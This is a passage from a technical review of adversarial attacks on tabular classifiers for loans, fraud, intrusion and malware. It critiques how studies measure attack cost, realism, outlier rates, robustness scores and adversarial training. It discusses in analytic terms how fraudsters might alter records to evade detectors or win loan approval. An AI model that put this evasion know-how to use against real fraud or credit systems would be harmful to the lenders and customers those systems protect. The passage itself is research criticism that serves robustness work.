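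Correlation with the label is also a doubtful guide to which columns people check, and Mathov and colleagues criticise it as a model of expert knowledge. The weights also apply to each column separately. If age and years in work have the same weight, a change that breaks the usual relationship between them gets the same penalty as an equally large change that preserves it.

Ballet and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty with discrete features. This is a serious gap for loan applications, because a loan officer might well check discrete features such as family status and housing.

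### Counting changed columns

Mathov and colleagues use a simpler measure of effort, the number of columns changed. Each change means another detail to falsify in real life. They define a valid attack by two conditions:

$$P(x^*\mid y)>\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad x^*_i=x_i\ \text{ for every fixed column } i.$$

The first condition requires the altered record $x^*$ to be likely enough among records with the true label $y$, so this is partly a density view. The condition is odd for a fraudster, because someone who won't repay wants to look like the people who do, but her record must remain plausible for a defaulter.

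In practice, their attack keeps the fixed columns unchanged but doesn't enforce the first condition, since its projection treats each column separately.

The attacks on their own surrogate model altered few columns, on average 2.3 of 52 on Home Credit, 3.5 of 126 in the intensive-care table and 5.3 of 157 in the Airbnb table. Most attacks altered only one or two columns, and on Home Credit and Airbnb most changes were to categories.

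However, the number of features changed can be a poor measure of what an attack costs. At the prices above, changing both the weekday and hour of a loan application costs 20 cents, while changing only the family status costs \$1,000.

The two papers also disagree about what an attacker can change. Mathov and colleagues give credit history as an example of something fixed, while Kireev and colleagues put a price on raising a credit score. Many columns treated as fixed can probably be changed, but at a high cost.

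### Objections to using costs

The prices are the easiest part of this view to criticize. Kireev and colleagues base theirs on hypothetical scenarios, and explicitly offer some only as examples. They reply that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands attackers who can forge a birth certificate for \$60 also withstands those who must pay \$100. Choosing an $\ell_p$ budget also requires judgement, since nothing in a loan table determines that $\varepsilon$ should be 0.3.

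The reply is correct, but guessing low can greatly reduce accuracy. On card payments, training against a \$30 budget hurt accuracy so much that ignoring the three changeable columns worked better. The paper's main stated limitation is the need to estimate costs, budgets and gains.

Costs vary between attackers too. Our tenant's sister might lend her an address for free, and a fraud ring can reuse one forged template for hundreds of applications. The bank could base its cost estimates on the best-equipped attacker it expects, or test several budgets, as Kireev and colleagues do.

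Their framework leaves out the cost of finding the attack because it lets the attacker query the model freely. Lunghi and colleagues instead treat every query as a real payment, after which the fraudster may lose the card. At \$20 a card, 100 failed attempts would cost \$2,000, while the average profit per successful attack on card payments was at most about \$200.

Failed attempts can make it worthwhile for a fraudster with few cards to imitate honest customers. Lunghi and colleagues compare their attack, which learns by trial and error, with mimicry, which draws values from a distribution fitted to genuine payments. On simulated payments, when the attacker could set every column, mimicry got 86% of frauds past a random forest. The learning attack got only 15% past over its first 300 attempts and 75% over 4,000.

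The result was different when the attacker could neither see nor set the columns that summarise the card's and the payment terminal's history. Against a neural network, mimicry succeeded 33% of the time and the learning attack 97% over 4,000 attempts. Against a random forest, both stayed below 30%. Mimicry drew its values without regard to the columns it couldn't control, so an amount that was ordinary overall could still be unusual for that card. These results don't show that matching the joint distribution would fail.

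Another objection is that some of the changes counted as attacks may not be attacks. Kireev and colleagues don't require the altered record to keep its true label, because they count as a threat any affordable change that achieves the attacker's goal. Yet on Home Credit they let an applicant raise her income by \$1 at a cost of \$1. If she actually earns more, she may now be able to repay, and the bank may be right to approve her.

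The most serious problem with counting changed columns is that it ignores how the columns depend on each other. Turning a childless person into a parent counts as one change whether the person is 18 or 35. Adding up a separate price for each column has the same fault. Kireev and colleagues say they avoided columns that depend on each other, but their Home Credit list includes three that do. These record whether an applicant's registered and home regions differ, whether her registered and work regions differ, and whether her home and work regions differ. Each costs \$100 to change. If all three regions match and an attack changes only the last column, the altered row describes an applicant whose home and work regions both match her registered region but differ from each other, which is impossible.

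The general cost function doesn't have to be a sum of separate costs for each column, so it could assign a joint cost to changes in related columns. An attacker can also face both a cost limit and the rules of the table. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) writes the objective of *CaFA* in this form, with one condition on the cost of the change and another requiring the altered record to obey the rules. If one rule required the three region columns to agree, a test with both conditions would exclude the impossible applicant but still include the parent living with family.

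## How often attacks leave the distribution, and whether discrete columns are the cause

FGSM can turn every record in one table into an outlier and none in another. He et al. found this when they compared their latent-space attack, which changes a record's code inside an autoencoder, with FGSM and PGD on six tables. The two tables with the fewest categorical columns had almost no outliers, which suggests that categories cause the drift. However, they attribute the drift to broken correlations as well as crossed category boundaries, and their experiment can't separate the two.

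### Outlier rates on six tables

The attacks targeted a multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network), TabTransformer, and a soft decision tree, which replaces hard splits with gradual ones so that it has a gradient. FGSM and PGD had a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and PGD took ten steps. Most results come from 500 test records per table, but German Credit had only 152.

To decide which records were outliers, He and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis distance between a record's latent code and the average code, with a threshold meant to contain 95% of clean records. These are the results for the perceptron, in order of the share of categorical columns:

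| Table | Columns | Categorical columns | FGSM outliers | PGD outliers | Latent attack outliers | FGSM success | Latent attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PenDigits | 16 | 0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 77.0% | 90.8% |
| Electricity | 8 | 13% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 59.6% | 80.2% |
| Phishing | 86 | 34% | 100% | 100% | 17.8% | 94.6% | 98.0% |
| German Credit | 19 | 58% | 78.0% | 21.3% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 9.4% |
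| Adult | 12 | 67% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 16.5% | 95.8% | 51.0% |
| Covertype | 54 | 81% | 100% | 100% | 36.1% | 92.4% | 88.7% |

PenDigits contains pen positions from handwritten digits, Electricity contains market prices, and Covertype describes patches of forest. The paper lists 10 numerical and 54 categorical columns for Covertype, which conflicts with its stated total of 54, so the 81% is based on the assumption that 44 are categorical.

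The split is similar for the other two models. FGSM turned about 90% of Adult records and all Phishing and Covertype records into outliers, but fewer than 1% of PenDigits and Electricity records.

The latent attack produced far fewer outliers than FGSM on the datasets where FGSM produced many, and slightly more on PenDigits and Electricity. It produced none on German Credit, but it rarely fooled the model there.

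### What else differs between the tables

Across the six tables, FGSM's outlier rate on the perceptron correlates at 0.83 with the share of categorical columns, but also at 0.78 with the length of the latent code and at 0.67 with the total number of columns. Six tables are too few to choose between these explanations.

The number of columns could matter even in a table without categories, because the squared distances of small moves add up across columns. Suppose all the columns are numerical and unrelated, and FGSM moves each one by half a standard deviation. A correct 95% test on the columns themselves would flag about 13% of the attacked records in a table of eight columns and about 45% in a table of 86.

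The tables also differ in size, from 1,000 records in German Credit to 581,012 in Covertype. An autoencoder has less to learn from in a small table, so its latent distances are less reliable.

Categorical columns can't explain why outlier rates differ within a single dataset, because the columns are the same for every attack and model. On German Credit, FGSM's outlier rate was 78% for the perceptron, 88% for the soft tree and 26% for TabTransformer, while PGD's rates were 21%, 66% and 21%.

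He and colleagues ran a version of PGD on the latent code, which better tests whether discrete columns are the cause. The decoder always returns whole categories, yet this attack's outlier rate on Adult was still 79.4% for the perceptron, slightly above the 78.2% for ordinary PGD. Their own attack changed the same kind of code and had a rate of 16.5%. The main difference is that it penalises the size of the change, while PGD may use its whole budget. In these results, the size of the change seems to have mattered more than whether the categories were valid.

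### Rounding a change of exactly one half

This experiment represented categories as integer codes. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, FGSM turns a code of 1 into 0.5 or 1.5, halfway to a neighboring code. The autoencoder's embedding lookup accepts only whole numbers, so some step must have converted these values to whole numbers before scoring.

He and colleagues write that discrete features "require post-hoc rounding" under FGSM and PGD, but they don't state whether or how they rounded them. At a budget of 0.5, the details matter a lot:

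- If the software drops the fraction, a code that FGSM lowers falls to the previous category, and a code that it raises stays where it was.
- If the software rounds ties to the nearest even number, as Python does by default, codes 1 and 3 always change and codes 0 and 2 never do.

PGD reaches the same halfway point in ten steps of 0.05, and tiny arithmetic errors could leave it on either side, which could explain some of the difference between FGSM and PGD on German Credit. The code is public, so anyone repeating the experiment could check which rule applied and try a budget of 0.4 or 0.6 instead.

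TabTransformer also uses embeddings for categories. If it looks up those embeddings by category code, no gradient reaches the codes, and FGSM can change only the numerical columns. The 90% outlier rate for TabTransformer on Adult would then come entirely from changes to four numerical columns.

### An outlier test inside the autoencoder

Scoring records by their latent codes can miss drift off the distribution. Suppose an encoder reduces age and years in work to a single number, the average of the two standardised values. A 40-year-old with 18 years in work and a 45-year-old with 13 both get a code of zero. The second applicant is well outside the band of real applicants, but the test gives both the same score.

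An encoder that turns the 16 columns of PenDigits into eight numbers must be insensitive to changes in at least eight directions around any record, so FGSM could push a record off the data in one of those directions without changing its code. The 0% for PenDigits is therefore weak evidence that its attacked records are realistic. This flaw can't explain the 100% for Phishing, because a record looks more ordinary when the encoder misses a change.

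The test also favours the latent attack, because it measures distance in the same space where that attack keeps its changes small. According to the printed formula, the test scores the altered code, not the decoded record, so decoder errors wouldn't affect the score. A fairer comparison would use a separate model of the data to score the final records from every attack.

The threshold is uncertain because the printed formula leaves the distance unsquared. If the formula was used as printed, a record with a code of eight numbers would count as an outlier only if its squared distance exceeded 240, instead of 15.5.

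The squared distance of the training codes from their mean averages eight, whatever their distribution, so at most one training record in 30 could have a squared distance above 240. If the software used the printed formula, we can learn little from the zeros for Electricity and PenDigits. If it used the correct one, the test should flag about 5% of clean records when the codes follow a bell-shaped distribution, so it is odd that FGSM on Electricity produced no outliers for any of the three models. An outlier rate for clean records would help show which formula was used, but the published results compare only attacks.

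### Multiplying success by realism

He and colleagues combine the two rates into an in-distribution success rate:

$$\text{IDSR} = \text{ASR}\times(1-O_r),$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and $O_r$ is the outlier rate. This equals the share of records that fool the model and pass the outlier test only if success and outlier status are independent. They may well not be, because a larger change can make both more likely. In that case the product is too high.

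The two rates still limit how far off it can be. The true share lies between

$$\max(0,\ \text{ASR}-O_r)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min(\text{ASR},\ 1-O_r).$$

For the perceptron on three of the tables, this gives:

| Table and attack | Reported IDSR | Possible true share |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, FGSM | 20.8% | 17.6–21.8% |
| Adult, latent attack | 42.6% | 34.5–51.0% |
| German Credit, PGD | 70.4% | 68.2–78.7% |
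| German Credit, latent attack | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Covertype, FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Covertype, latent attack | 56.7% | 52.6–63.9% |

The latent attack beats FGSM on Adult and Covertype whatever the true shares are, and PGD beats the latent attack on German Credit by at least 58 points. Multiplying the rates is a mistake that the experiment could avoid by counting the records that meet both conditions, but correcting it wouldn't change these rankings. The doubts about rounding and the outlier test are more serious.

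### Drift in tables without categories

*TabAttackBench* covers more tables and checks the records themselves for outliers, using the Mahalanobis distance and a threshold with the correct square root. It tests five attacks on four models (logistic regression, a perceptron and two transformers) and eleven tables, eight of them entirely numerical. The attacks are FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random starting point.

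These are the ranges of outlier rates across the four models on five of the tables:

| Table | Type | FGSM, BIM and PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Mixed | at or near 100% | 14–34% | 20–46% |
| COMPAS | Mixed | 100% | 6–9% | 22–51% |
| Electricity | Mixed | 60–88% | 2–9% | 12–39% |
| house_16H | Numerical | near 100% | 36–65% | 38–74% |
| jm1 | Numerical | 100% | 16–78% | 52–83% |

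Outlier rates are no lower on the numerical tables than on the mixed ones. On a numerical table of breast-cancer measurements, even Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool had outlier rates between 67% and 93%. There are exceptions, such as BIM's rate of only 11% for one of the transformers on the speech table phoneme. But the low rate for PenDigits in the other experiment clearly doesn't generalise to every table without categories.

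Both studies ran FGSM on the Electricity dataset. The attack's outlier rate was zero in the latent-space experiment and at least 60% in the benchmark, although the table had the same single categorical column both times. The studies differed in column scaling, attack budget, models and the space in which the outlier test measured distance. An attack's outlier rate on a table means little without those details.

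### Which columns the attacks changed

The benchmark also reports how many entries each attack changed. On the neural networks, FGSM, BIM, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool changed almost no categorical entries. The Electricity dataset, for example, has seven numerical columns and one categorical column, which is encoded as seven one-hot entries. FGSM and BIM changed 99% of the numerical entries and none of the categorical ones, so their outliers on those networks must come from the numerical columns.

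The evidence from Adult is slightly less clear. The attacks changed between 0% and 1% of its 99 one-hot entries, and 1% is about one entry per record. Changing even one entry can break the constant sum of a one-hot block, which may greatly increase the Mahalanobis distance.

He et al. interpret these counts as an "algorithmic preference" for continuous columns. FGSM can't have such a preference, because it ignores the size of each slope. More likely, the slopes for the categories were exactly zero, which would happen if the networks converted each one-hot block back to a category number and then looked up an embedding.

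The results for logistic regression support this explanation. Its one-hot entries have nonzero gradients, and FGSM, BIM and PGD changed 40% to 52% of them. If an attack keeps every entry between 0 and 1, it can't lower a zero or raise a one, so roughly half of its attempted changes have no effect.

PGD was the only attack that regularly changed categories on the neural networks, where it altered about half of the entries. Its random start accounts for this, because it moves every entry up or down at random and clipping cancels about half of those moves. If the slopes are zero, no later step changes the entries again, and much of PGD's apparent success with categories would be noise left over from the start.

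The benchmark shows that an attack can push data off-distribution by changing only numerical columns. It doesn't show that discrete columns are harmless, because most of the attacks barely changed those columns when run against the neural networks.

### Budgets and baselines in the benchmark

The benchmark states that its comparisons use a common budget of 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD. The reported distances contradict this. Adult has 105 entries after encoding, so with a budget of 0.3 no record could move further than

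$$0.3\times\sqrt{105}\approx 3.07.$$

Yet PGD's average distance on the perceptron was 4.42. An appendix lists the best budget for each model and table, and for this combination it is 1. The distances for other tables are also consistent with the listed budgets. On the breast-cancer table, PGD moved records more than six times as far as BIM when attacking one transformer, and the budgets were 1 for PGD and 0.1 for BIM.

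The outlier rates probably also come from attacks with these unequal budgets. For Electricity, the listed budget is 0.3 for logistic regression and 0.1 for each neural network, on columns scaled from 0 to 1. Comparisons between tables or models therefore mix the effect of the data with that of the budget.

The test also flags many clean records. On jm1, a table of software code measurements, the Carlini–Wagner attack had an outlier rate of at least 16% for every model, including logistic regression, where it changed no columns. At least 16% of clean records therefore fail a test designed to flag 5%. The threshold is accurate only for bell-shaped data, and code measurements are often heavily skewed.

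This baseline makes the lower rates for Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool hard to interpret, because part of each rate may come from records that were unusual before the attack. It doesn't undermine a jump from 16% to 100%.

### Gradients or any search for errors

FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool all use gradients, but their outlier rates differ greatly. On the Electricity dataset, Carlini–Wagner fooled three of the four models almost every time with outlier rates of 2% to 9%, so following a gradient doesn't force an attack off the distribution. The attacks with the highest rates use a perturbation budget to change nearly every numerical column, while Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool look for the smallest change that fools the model.

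A random step can also leave the distribution. At the invented bank, moving age and years in work by half a standard deviation each put about 7% of records over the density threshold when the move was along the band and 82% when it was across the band. An attacker who chose each direction by coin toss would average about 44%. A gradient would exceed that average only if it chose the crossing direction more than half the time. To show that the gradient is responsible, a study would need to compare FGSM with random steps of the same size.

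Attacks that don't use gradients could provide another comparison, but most studies of them measure success and effort instead of realism. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, attack models using only the predicted label. They rank columns by their influence on the prediction, change one column at a time, and keep each value within its valid range or list of categories. Once a change fools the model, they move the record back toward the original as far as they can.

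Their targeted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on every combination of eight models and five tables. The main results give success rates and numbers of rounds, but no outlier rates.

Each record in Kazoom and colleagues' tic-tac-toe table is the board at the end of a game, with an x, an o or a blank in each of nine squares. There are 19,683 ways to fill the squares, but only 958 of them can end a game in which x moves first. An attack that replaces an x with an o always produces an impossible board, because the players take turns. Kazoom and colleagues report a success rate of 100% on this table for all eight models. They did not report how many of the altered boards were possible, although they could have counted them because all the possible boards are known.

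*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) compares the realism of two attacks that query the target model with that of five gradient attacks that work on a substitute network. It tests the results on four tree-based models. When an attack changes a column, regression models adjust the columns that depend on it.

Their outlier test compares an altered record with clean records from the class the model now predicts. If an attack turns a refused loan application into an approved one, the test compares it with approved applications. This is sensible because a record can look ordinary for the whole table but unusual for its new class.

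Itzhakev and colleagues compare complete attack strategies that differ in several ways, so the design still can't isolate the gradient's effect on outlier rates. The query attacks start with a large change that fools the model and then shrink it, while the gradient attacks start from the original record and change only selected columns. One of the query attacks, HopSkipJump, even estimates a gradient from the model's outputs.

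The exhaustive search that chose the dependant who owns a home used no gradient, so there is at least a logical reason to expect any search that ignores density to leave the distribution.

### An experiment that would isolate discreteness

None of these studies varies the number of categorical columns while holding everything else constant. An artificial table would make this possible, because its joint distribution is known. One could generate 50,000 records with 20 correlated numerical columns from a multivariate normal distribution, then make five versions of the table by splitting 0, 5, 10, 15 or all 20 columns into four equal categories each. The records, the table's size and the underlying relations would stay the same.

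In every version, the true label should depend only on the four groups in each column. Otherwise, splitting a column would also remove information needed to predict the label.

One-hot encoding would turn 20 inputs into 80, so a rise in outliers might come from the extra inputs. Repeating the experiment with integer codes would test this, because the number of inputs would stay at 20. The gradient should also reach the categorical inputs in every model, so none of the models can use a lookup that blocks it.

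Each version would then face four attacks:

1. FGSM, with its output left as it is.
2. FGSM, with every category rounded to a valid value.
3. A random step of the same size, with the same rounding.
4. A search that tries whole values and never uses a gradient.

Matching the size of the changes is the hardest part. Swapping one group for its neighbour moves the underlying column by an average of about 0.65 standard deviations between the two middle groups, and about 0.95 between an outer group and a middle one. A budget that lets numerical columns move by only 0.1 would make categories look worse because their smallest change is larger. A fair control would let some numerical columns move only in jumps of the same size as a swap.

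The known distribution gives the probability of any combination of groups and the density of the remaining numerical values. The experimenter could set a density threshold in each version so that exactly 5% of clean records fall below it. The experimenter should count half-categories separately and, for every attack, directly count the share of records that both fool the model and pass the density test.

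If the outlier rate rises with the number of categories only for unrounded FGSM, half-categories are the cause and rounding is an adequate fix. If it also rises for rounded FGSM but not for the random step, the gradient is producing bad swaps. If it rises for all four attacks but not in the numerical columns with equal jumps, that suggests the categories themselves are the cause. If it rises in those numerical columns too, the cause is the size of the jumps.

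A smaller version of the test could use PenDigits, where FGSM's reported outlier rate was zero. It would split the 16 pen coordinates into bands, a few columns at a time, and rerun the same attack. Because the true distribution is unknown, the test would need a density model trained on the original coordinates and kept fixed throughout. Bands would have to be converted back to coordinates before scoring. Clean records put through the same conversion would show how many outliers the banding creates on its own.

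## Whether off-distribution records matter for detection, robustness scores and training

A bank can refuse off-distribution applications without knowing what caused the drift, but it may also turn away honest applicants.

### Refusing unlikely records

Xu and colleagues tested this defence against M-Attack, their attack on mixed tables, which penalises Mahalanobis distance. To estimate how common a record is, they used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every training record and adds up the bumps. They attacked a small neural network using tables of online payments (IEEE-CIS), loan applications (Home Credit) and advertising clicks (Criteo).

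By this estimate, M-Attack's records were much less likely than clean records when the attack had no distance penalty, but most had high likelihoods when the penalty was strong.

A separate test used a filter that rejected any record whose likelihood fell below the 10th percentile of clean records. An attack counted as successful only if it turned a correct prediction into a wrong one and the record passed the filter. On IEEE-CIS and Criteo, M-Attack succeeded more often than two attacks that changed the numerical columns first and then the categorical ones. On Home Credit, all three attacks had high success rates despite the filter.

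The filter test didn't compare M-Attack with and without its penalty, so it doesn't show how many more attacks the penalty got past the filter. The likelihoods suggest that the filter would stop many more records without the penalty. Kernel density estimates become unreliable when a table has many columns, and IEEE-CIS has 140, so a better density model might have stopped more attacks.

A threshold at the 10th percentile refuses one honest record in ten by construction. Suppose the invented bank receives 10,000 applications a year, and 100 of them are attacks that move age and years in work half a standard deviation across the band. A filter on those two columns would catch about 89 of the attacks and refuse 990 honest applicants, so only about one in twelve refused applications would be an attack. If the attacks moved along the band instead, the filter would catch about 13 of them, hardly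 better than refusing applications at random.

A stricter definition of "unlikely" seems to give a better tradeoff here. With the threshold at the 1st percentile, the filter would reject 99 honest applicants and still catch about 61 of the attacks that cross the band.

The bank would also refuse the same kinds of people every year. If it applied the 10th-percentile rule to family status and housing alone, it would refuse every dependant who rents and everyone who lives with family and is single or a parent. The bank could send these applications to a clerk instead of rejecting them, but at 20 minutes each, the 1,079 applications in the first example would take about 360 hours.

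An attacker who knows about the filter can account for it when designing the attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reported that an attack on handwritten digits could evade a kernel density detector once the attack included a penalty for detection.

Such an attacker's success depends on where the model makes its mistakes. Suppose the single tenant needs 1.0 more points for her loan. If the filter rejects her impossible claim to be a dependant who owns a home, she can claim to be a parent who owns one and still get the loan. But if she needs 1.2 points, only the impossible claim would raise her score enough, so the filter stops her however well she understands it.

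There is little evidence on how often real tables resemble the second case. Of the 53 studies in the 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 19 tested their attacks against a defence, and the review names only one that used a detector. That detector, for network traffic, combines three models. One examines the columns an attacker can change directly, another examines the columns that depend on them, and the third examines the columns that can't change.

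### How invalid records distort a robustness score

Researchers usually score a model by how often attacks fool it. If the attacks produce values partway between categories, the model can look weaker than it is, because its score includes mistakes on records that nobody could submit. An attack that handles discrete columns badly can make the model look stronger than it is, because the attack's failures are counted as robustness.

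AURORA, a testing tool by Silva and colleagues, shows both effects. It checks for invalid one-hot blocks, such as half-categories. It also measures how far an attack moved the record, by adding the Euclidean distance in the scaled numerical columns to the number of changed one-hot entries. It compares this distance with a threshold,

$$T=2C+\sum_j\left|\text{median}(X_j)\right|,$$

where $C$ is the number of categorical columns and $X_j$ holds the clean values of numerical column $j$. The factor of 2 is there because a change of category alters two one-hot entries. Above the threshold, each invalid block adds a further penalty to the distance. AURORA then multiplies the attack's success rate by

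$$\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x=0,\\[2pt] 1-0.9\,x/T & \text{if } 0<x\le T,\\[2pt] \dfrac{T}{20\,(x-T/2)} & \text{if } x>T,\end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the amount by which the distance exceeds $T$. At twice the threshold, for example, an attack keeps a tenth of its success rate.

Silva and colleagues tried the tool on CatBoost, a boosted tree model, trained to recognise network intrusions from four columns. Two are numerical (the bytes sent and the longest gap between packets), and two are categorical (the protocol and the state of the connection). The model classified 99.3% of 1,000 test records correctly. They ran most attacks in two versions, one with its output left alone and one that rounded whole-number columns and restored valid categories at the end. These are the results when the attack could aim for any wrong class:

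| Attack | Output | Distance | Predictions changed | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | Designed for tables | 2.05 | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| HopSkipJump | Corrected | 4.0 | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| HopSkipJump | Uncorrected | 147.2 | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| Boundary Attack | Corrected | 2.0 | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| Boundary Attack | Uncorrected | 147.2 | 68.8% | 0.1% |
| ZOO | Either | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The 10.2% is presumably a slip, since the adjustment can't raise a rate.

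In the uncorrected HopSkipJump records, some one-hot entries, which should be 0 or 1, reached 247,739. The model's 81.8% failure rate on these records overstates its weakness, because correcting them nearly halves the rate.

Testing with only the corrected Boundary Attack would lead to the opposite mistake, overestimating the model's robustness. The model kept 90.1% accuracy against that attack but only 11.3% against A2PM. The corrected attacks restore valid categories only after they have finished, which can make a successful attack fail. A2PM swaps in combinations of categories from a stored list of valid ones, so its records don't need this correction.

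ZOO failed completely, probably because it estimates slopes from tiny changes to the input, and a tree's output is flat almost everywhere. Its failure is very little evidence that the model is robust.

AURORA calculates a score out of 100 by subtracting the average of three rates from 100: the adjusted success rate of attacks that aim for a chosen class, the adjusted share of changed predictions, and the relative fall in accuracy. With A2PM and the corrected attacks, the model scored 65 when AURORA averaged over attacks, and 13 when it used only the most effective attack for each aim. With the uncorrected attacks, the scores were 83 and 73.

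The average score of 65 includes ZOO's zeros. Leaving ZOO out would lower the average to about 54 by the same formula and move the model from "robust" to "moderately robust" on AURORA's scale. The worst-case score of 13 is much more useful because an ineffective attack can't raise it.

The model therefore looks more robust when the attacks are invalid. Silva and colleagues present the figures of 83 and 73 as a warning that someone who tests a model with unsuitable attacks may wrongly think it is safe. The warning is fair, but the adjustment contributes to the problem by treating an invalid success almost as a failed attack, even though an invalid record isn't evidence of either weakness or strength.

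AURORA is inconsistent because it adjusts other terms in the score but not the fall in accuracy, which accounts for nearly all of the 27 points the model lost in the uncorrected worst case. Adjusting that term too would raise the scores further, and the model would get almost 100 even though the attacks never properly tested it.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* has a similar problem because it counts every record that breaks a rule as a failed attack. On botnet data, one network appeared to withstand the paper's gradient attack, but a search attack then reduced its accuracy to zero. A robustness score is easier to interpret alongside the share of attacked records that were valid, because an attack that produces almost no valid records hasn't tested the model.

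AURORA's threshold also allows too many categorical changes. In the case study it was about 4.03, of which 4 came from the two categorical columns. An attack could therefore change both categories without penalty, and HopSkipJump's typical corrected record seems to have had both changed. In Adult, an attack could change all eight categorical columns. The threshold also doesn't account for which values can occur together, so it wouldn't penalize UDP traffic that ends in a reset, which only TCP connections have. Silva and colleagues leave such relations to future work.

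An invalid record can go unpenalized because AURORA adds the penalty only when the distance exceeds the threshold. At the invented bank, which also has two categorical columns, a family status of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) changes three one-hot entries, so the distance is about 3 if the numerical columns barely move. The threshold is at least 4, so the impossible record counts as a full success.

The numerical part of the threshold has a different fault. It uses medians, which measure the centre of a column's values rather than their spread. If the bank scales age from 0 at 18 to 1 at 78, a median age of 40 adds 0.37 to the threshold. If it standardises age instead, the same median adds nothing.

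### How often published attacks check their records

Few studies that publish attack success rates also check whether the records look real. All 53 studies reviewed by Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how often their attack worked. Of these, 44 considered at least some of the table's rules, 28 considered relations between columns, and only 11 considered plausibility, while 37 left it out entirely.

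Even the figure of 11 is too favourable. Two of those studies only rounded whole-number features and kept values within their ranges, which wouldn't exclude a dependant who owns a home. Another used an $\ell_p$ norm as a stand-in. One measured the distance from each altered record to its nearest neighbour in the training data, which at least compares the whole record with real ones.

Thirteen studies relied on implicit methods, mostly generative models, to preserve the relations between columns. These methods may not work well. The review cites a study by Stoian and colleagues in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke the table's rules.

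### Attacks compared with random noise

An attack can also have a high success rate because the model fails on almost any perturbed record, in which case the gradient contributes little. To distinguish the two cases, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, compared an attack with random noise under the same budget on two foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, and on XGBoost.

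They trained a neural network to imitate each model's probabilities, then ran 50 steps of a PGD variant using that network's gradients instead of the model's own. They tested the altered records on the original model. For the comparison, they changed each column by a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. They counted only records that the model had classified correctly beforehand.

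The two datasets contain network traffic, with 75 columns in CIC-IDS2017 and 114 in N-BaIoT. On N-BaIoT, the attack's advantage over noise reached 54 percentage points for TabPFN-2.5 and 52 for XGBoost. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the attack fooled XGBoost on 64.7% of records, while noise fooled it on 26.1%. For TabICL, the attack's advantage grew from almost nothing at $\varepsilon=0.05$ to 51 points at $\varepsilon=0.5$.

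On CIC-IDS2017, the largest gaps between the success rates of the attack and noise were 38 points for TabPFN-2.5 and 39 for XGBoost. For TabICL, by contrast, the gap fell from 35 points at $\varepsilon=0.05$ to less than one point at $\varepsilon=0.5$. Reporting only the attack's success rate at the larger budget would therefore overstate the gradient's contribution.

The comparison probably overstates the gradient's advantage slightly. An attack that pushes every column to its limit moves the record about 1.7 times as far in Euclidean distance as noise drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Noise that moved every column by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down at random, would be a fairer comparison.

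All the inputs were numerical, so the results don't cover categorical columns. Nassiri and colleagues let the attack change every column without enforcing relations between them, and they warn that the altered records may not correspond to possible traffic. Noise also breaks these relations, so TabICL may be failing on any record that leaves the distribution, but we can't tell without outlier rates for both the attacked and the noisy records.

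### Training on unrealistic records

Researchers often harden a model by training it on attacked records with their correct labels. Realistic attacks make this slow. AIMED, an attack that edits Windows malware and runs each new version to check that it still works, takes about 45 seconds per example, so 1,500 examples take about 19 hours. PGD makes 1,500 in about three seconds. If its unrealistic examples protected a model just as well, few defenders would have reason to spend the extra time on realistic ones.

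Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on three tasks:

- For text, the realistic attack was TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. The unrealistic one was DeepWordBug, which misspells them, as in "pKorly" for "poorly".
- For botnets, the realistic attack was FENCE, which changes related traffic columns together. The unrealistic one was PGD.
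- For malware, the realistic attack was AIMED. The unrealistic ones were PGD and two versions of a genetic search, one of which obeyed known rules about the columns.

These are the accuracies that the models kept against the realistic attack, with PGD as the unrealistic attack for malware:

| Task | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic examples | Hardened on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
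| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Unrealistic examples gave full protection against FENCE, partial protection against TextFooler and practically none against AIMED.

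The botnet result is the most relevant to tables, and it suggests that training examples need not be realistic. All of PGD's botnet records broke the table's rules, yet training on them protected the network as well as training on FENCE's did, and it harmed performance on clean data less. On Virut, the network's chance of ranking a random botnet record above a random normal one fell from 80.0% to 78.8% after training on PGD's records, and to 71.9% after training on FENCE's.

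In the malware task, training on examples from the constrained genetic search left accuracy at 75.8%, slightly below the model with no hardening, even though all the examples satisfied the known rules. The examples were still unrealistic because rules about columns can't guarantee that a working program exists with those values.

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to the direction and size of the changes. They measured direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97 for text and botnets, but only 0.39 for malware. They measured size by dividing the length of the change by the distance to the nearest correctly classified record of the class the attacker wants.

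Direction separates malware from the other tasks, but neither direction nor size explains why hardening worked so much better for botnet detection than for text. The misspellings and synonyms were similar in both direction and size, yet hardening with misspellings gave only partial protection. On Neris, hardening gave complete protection even though FENCE's changes were about four times as large as PGD's.

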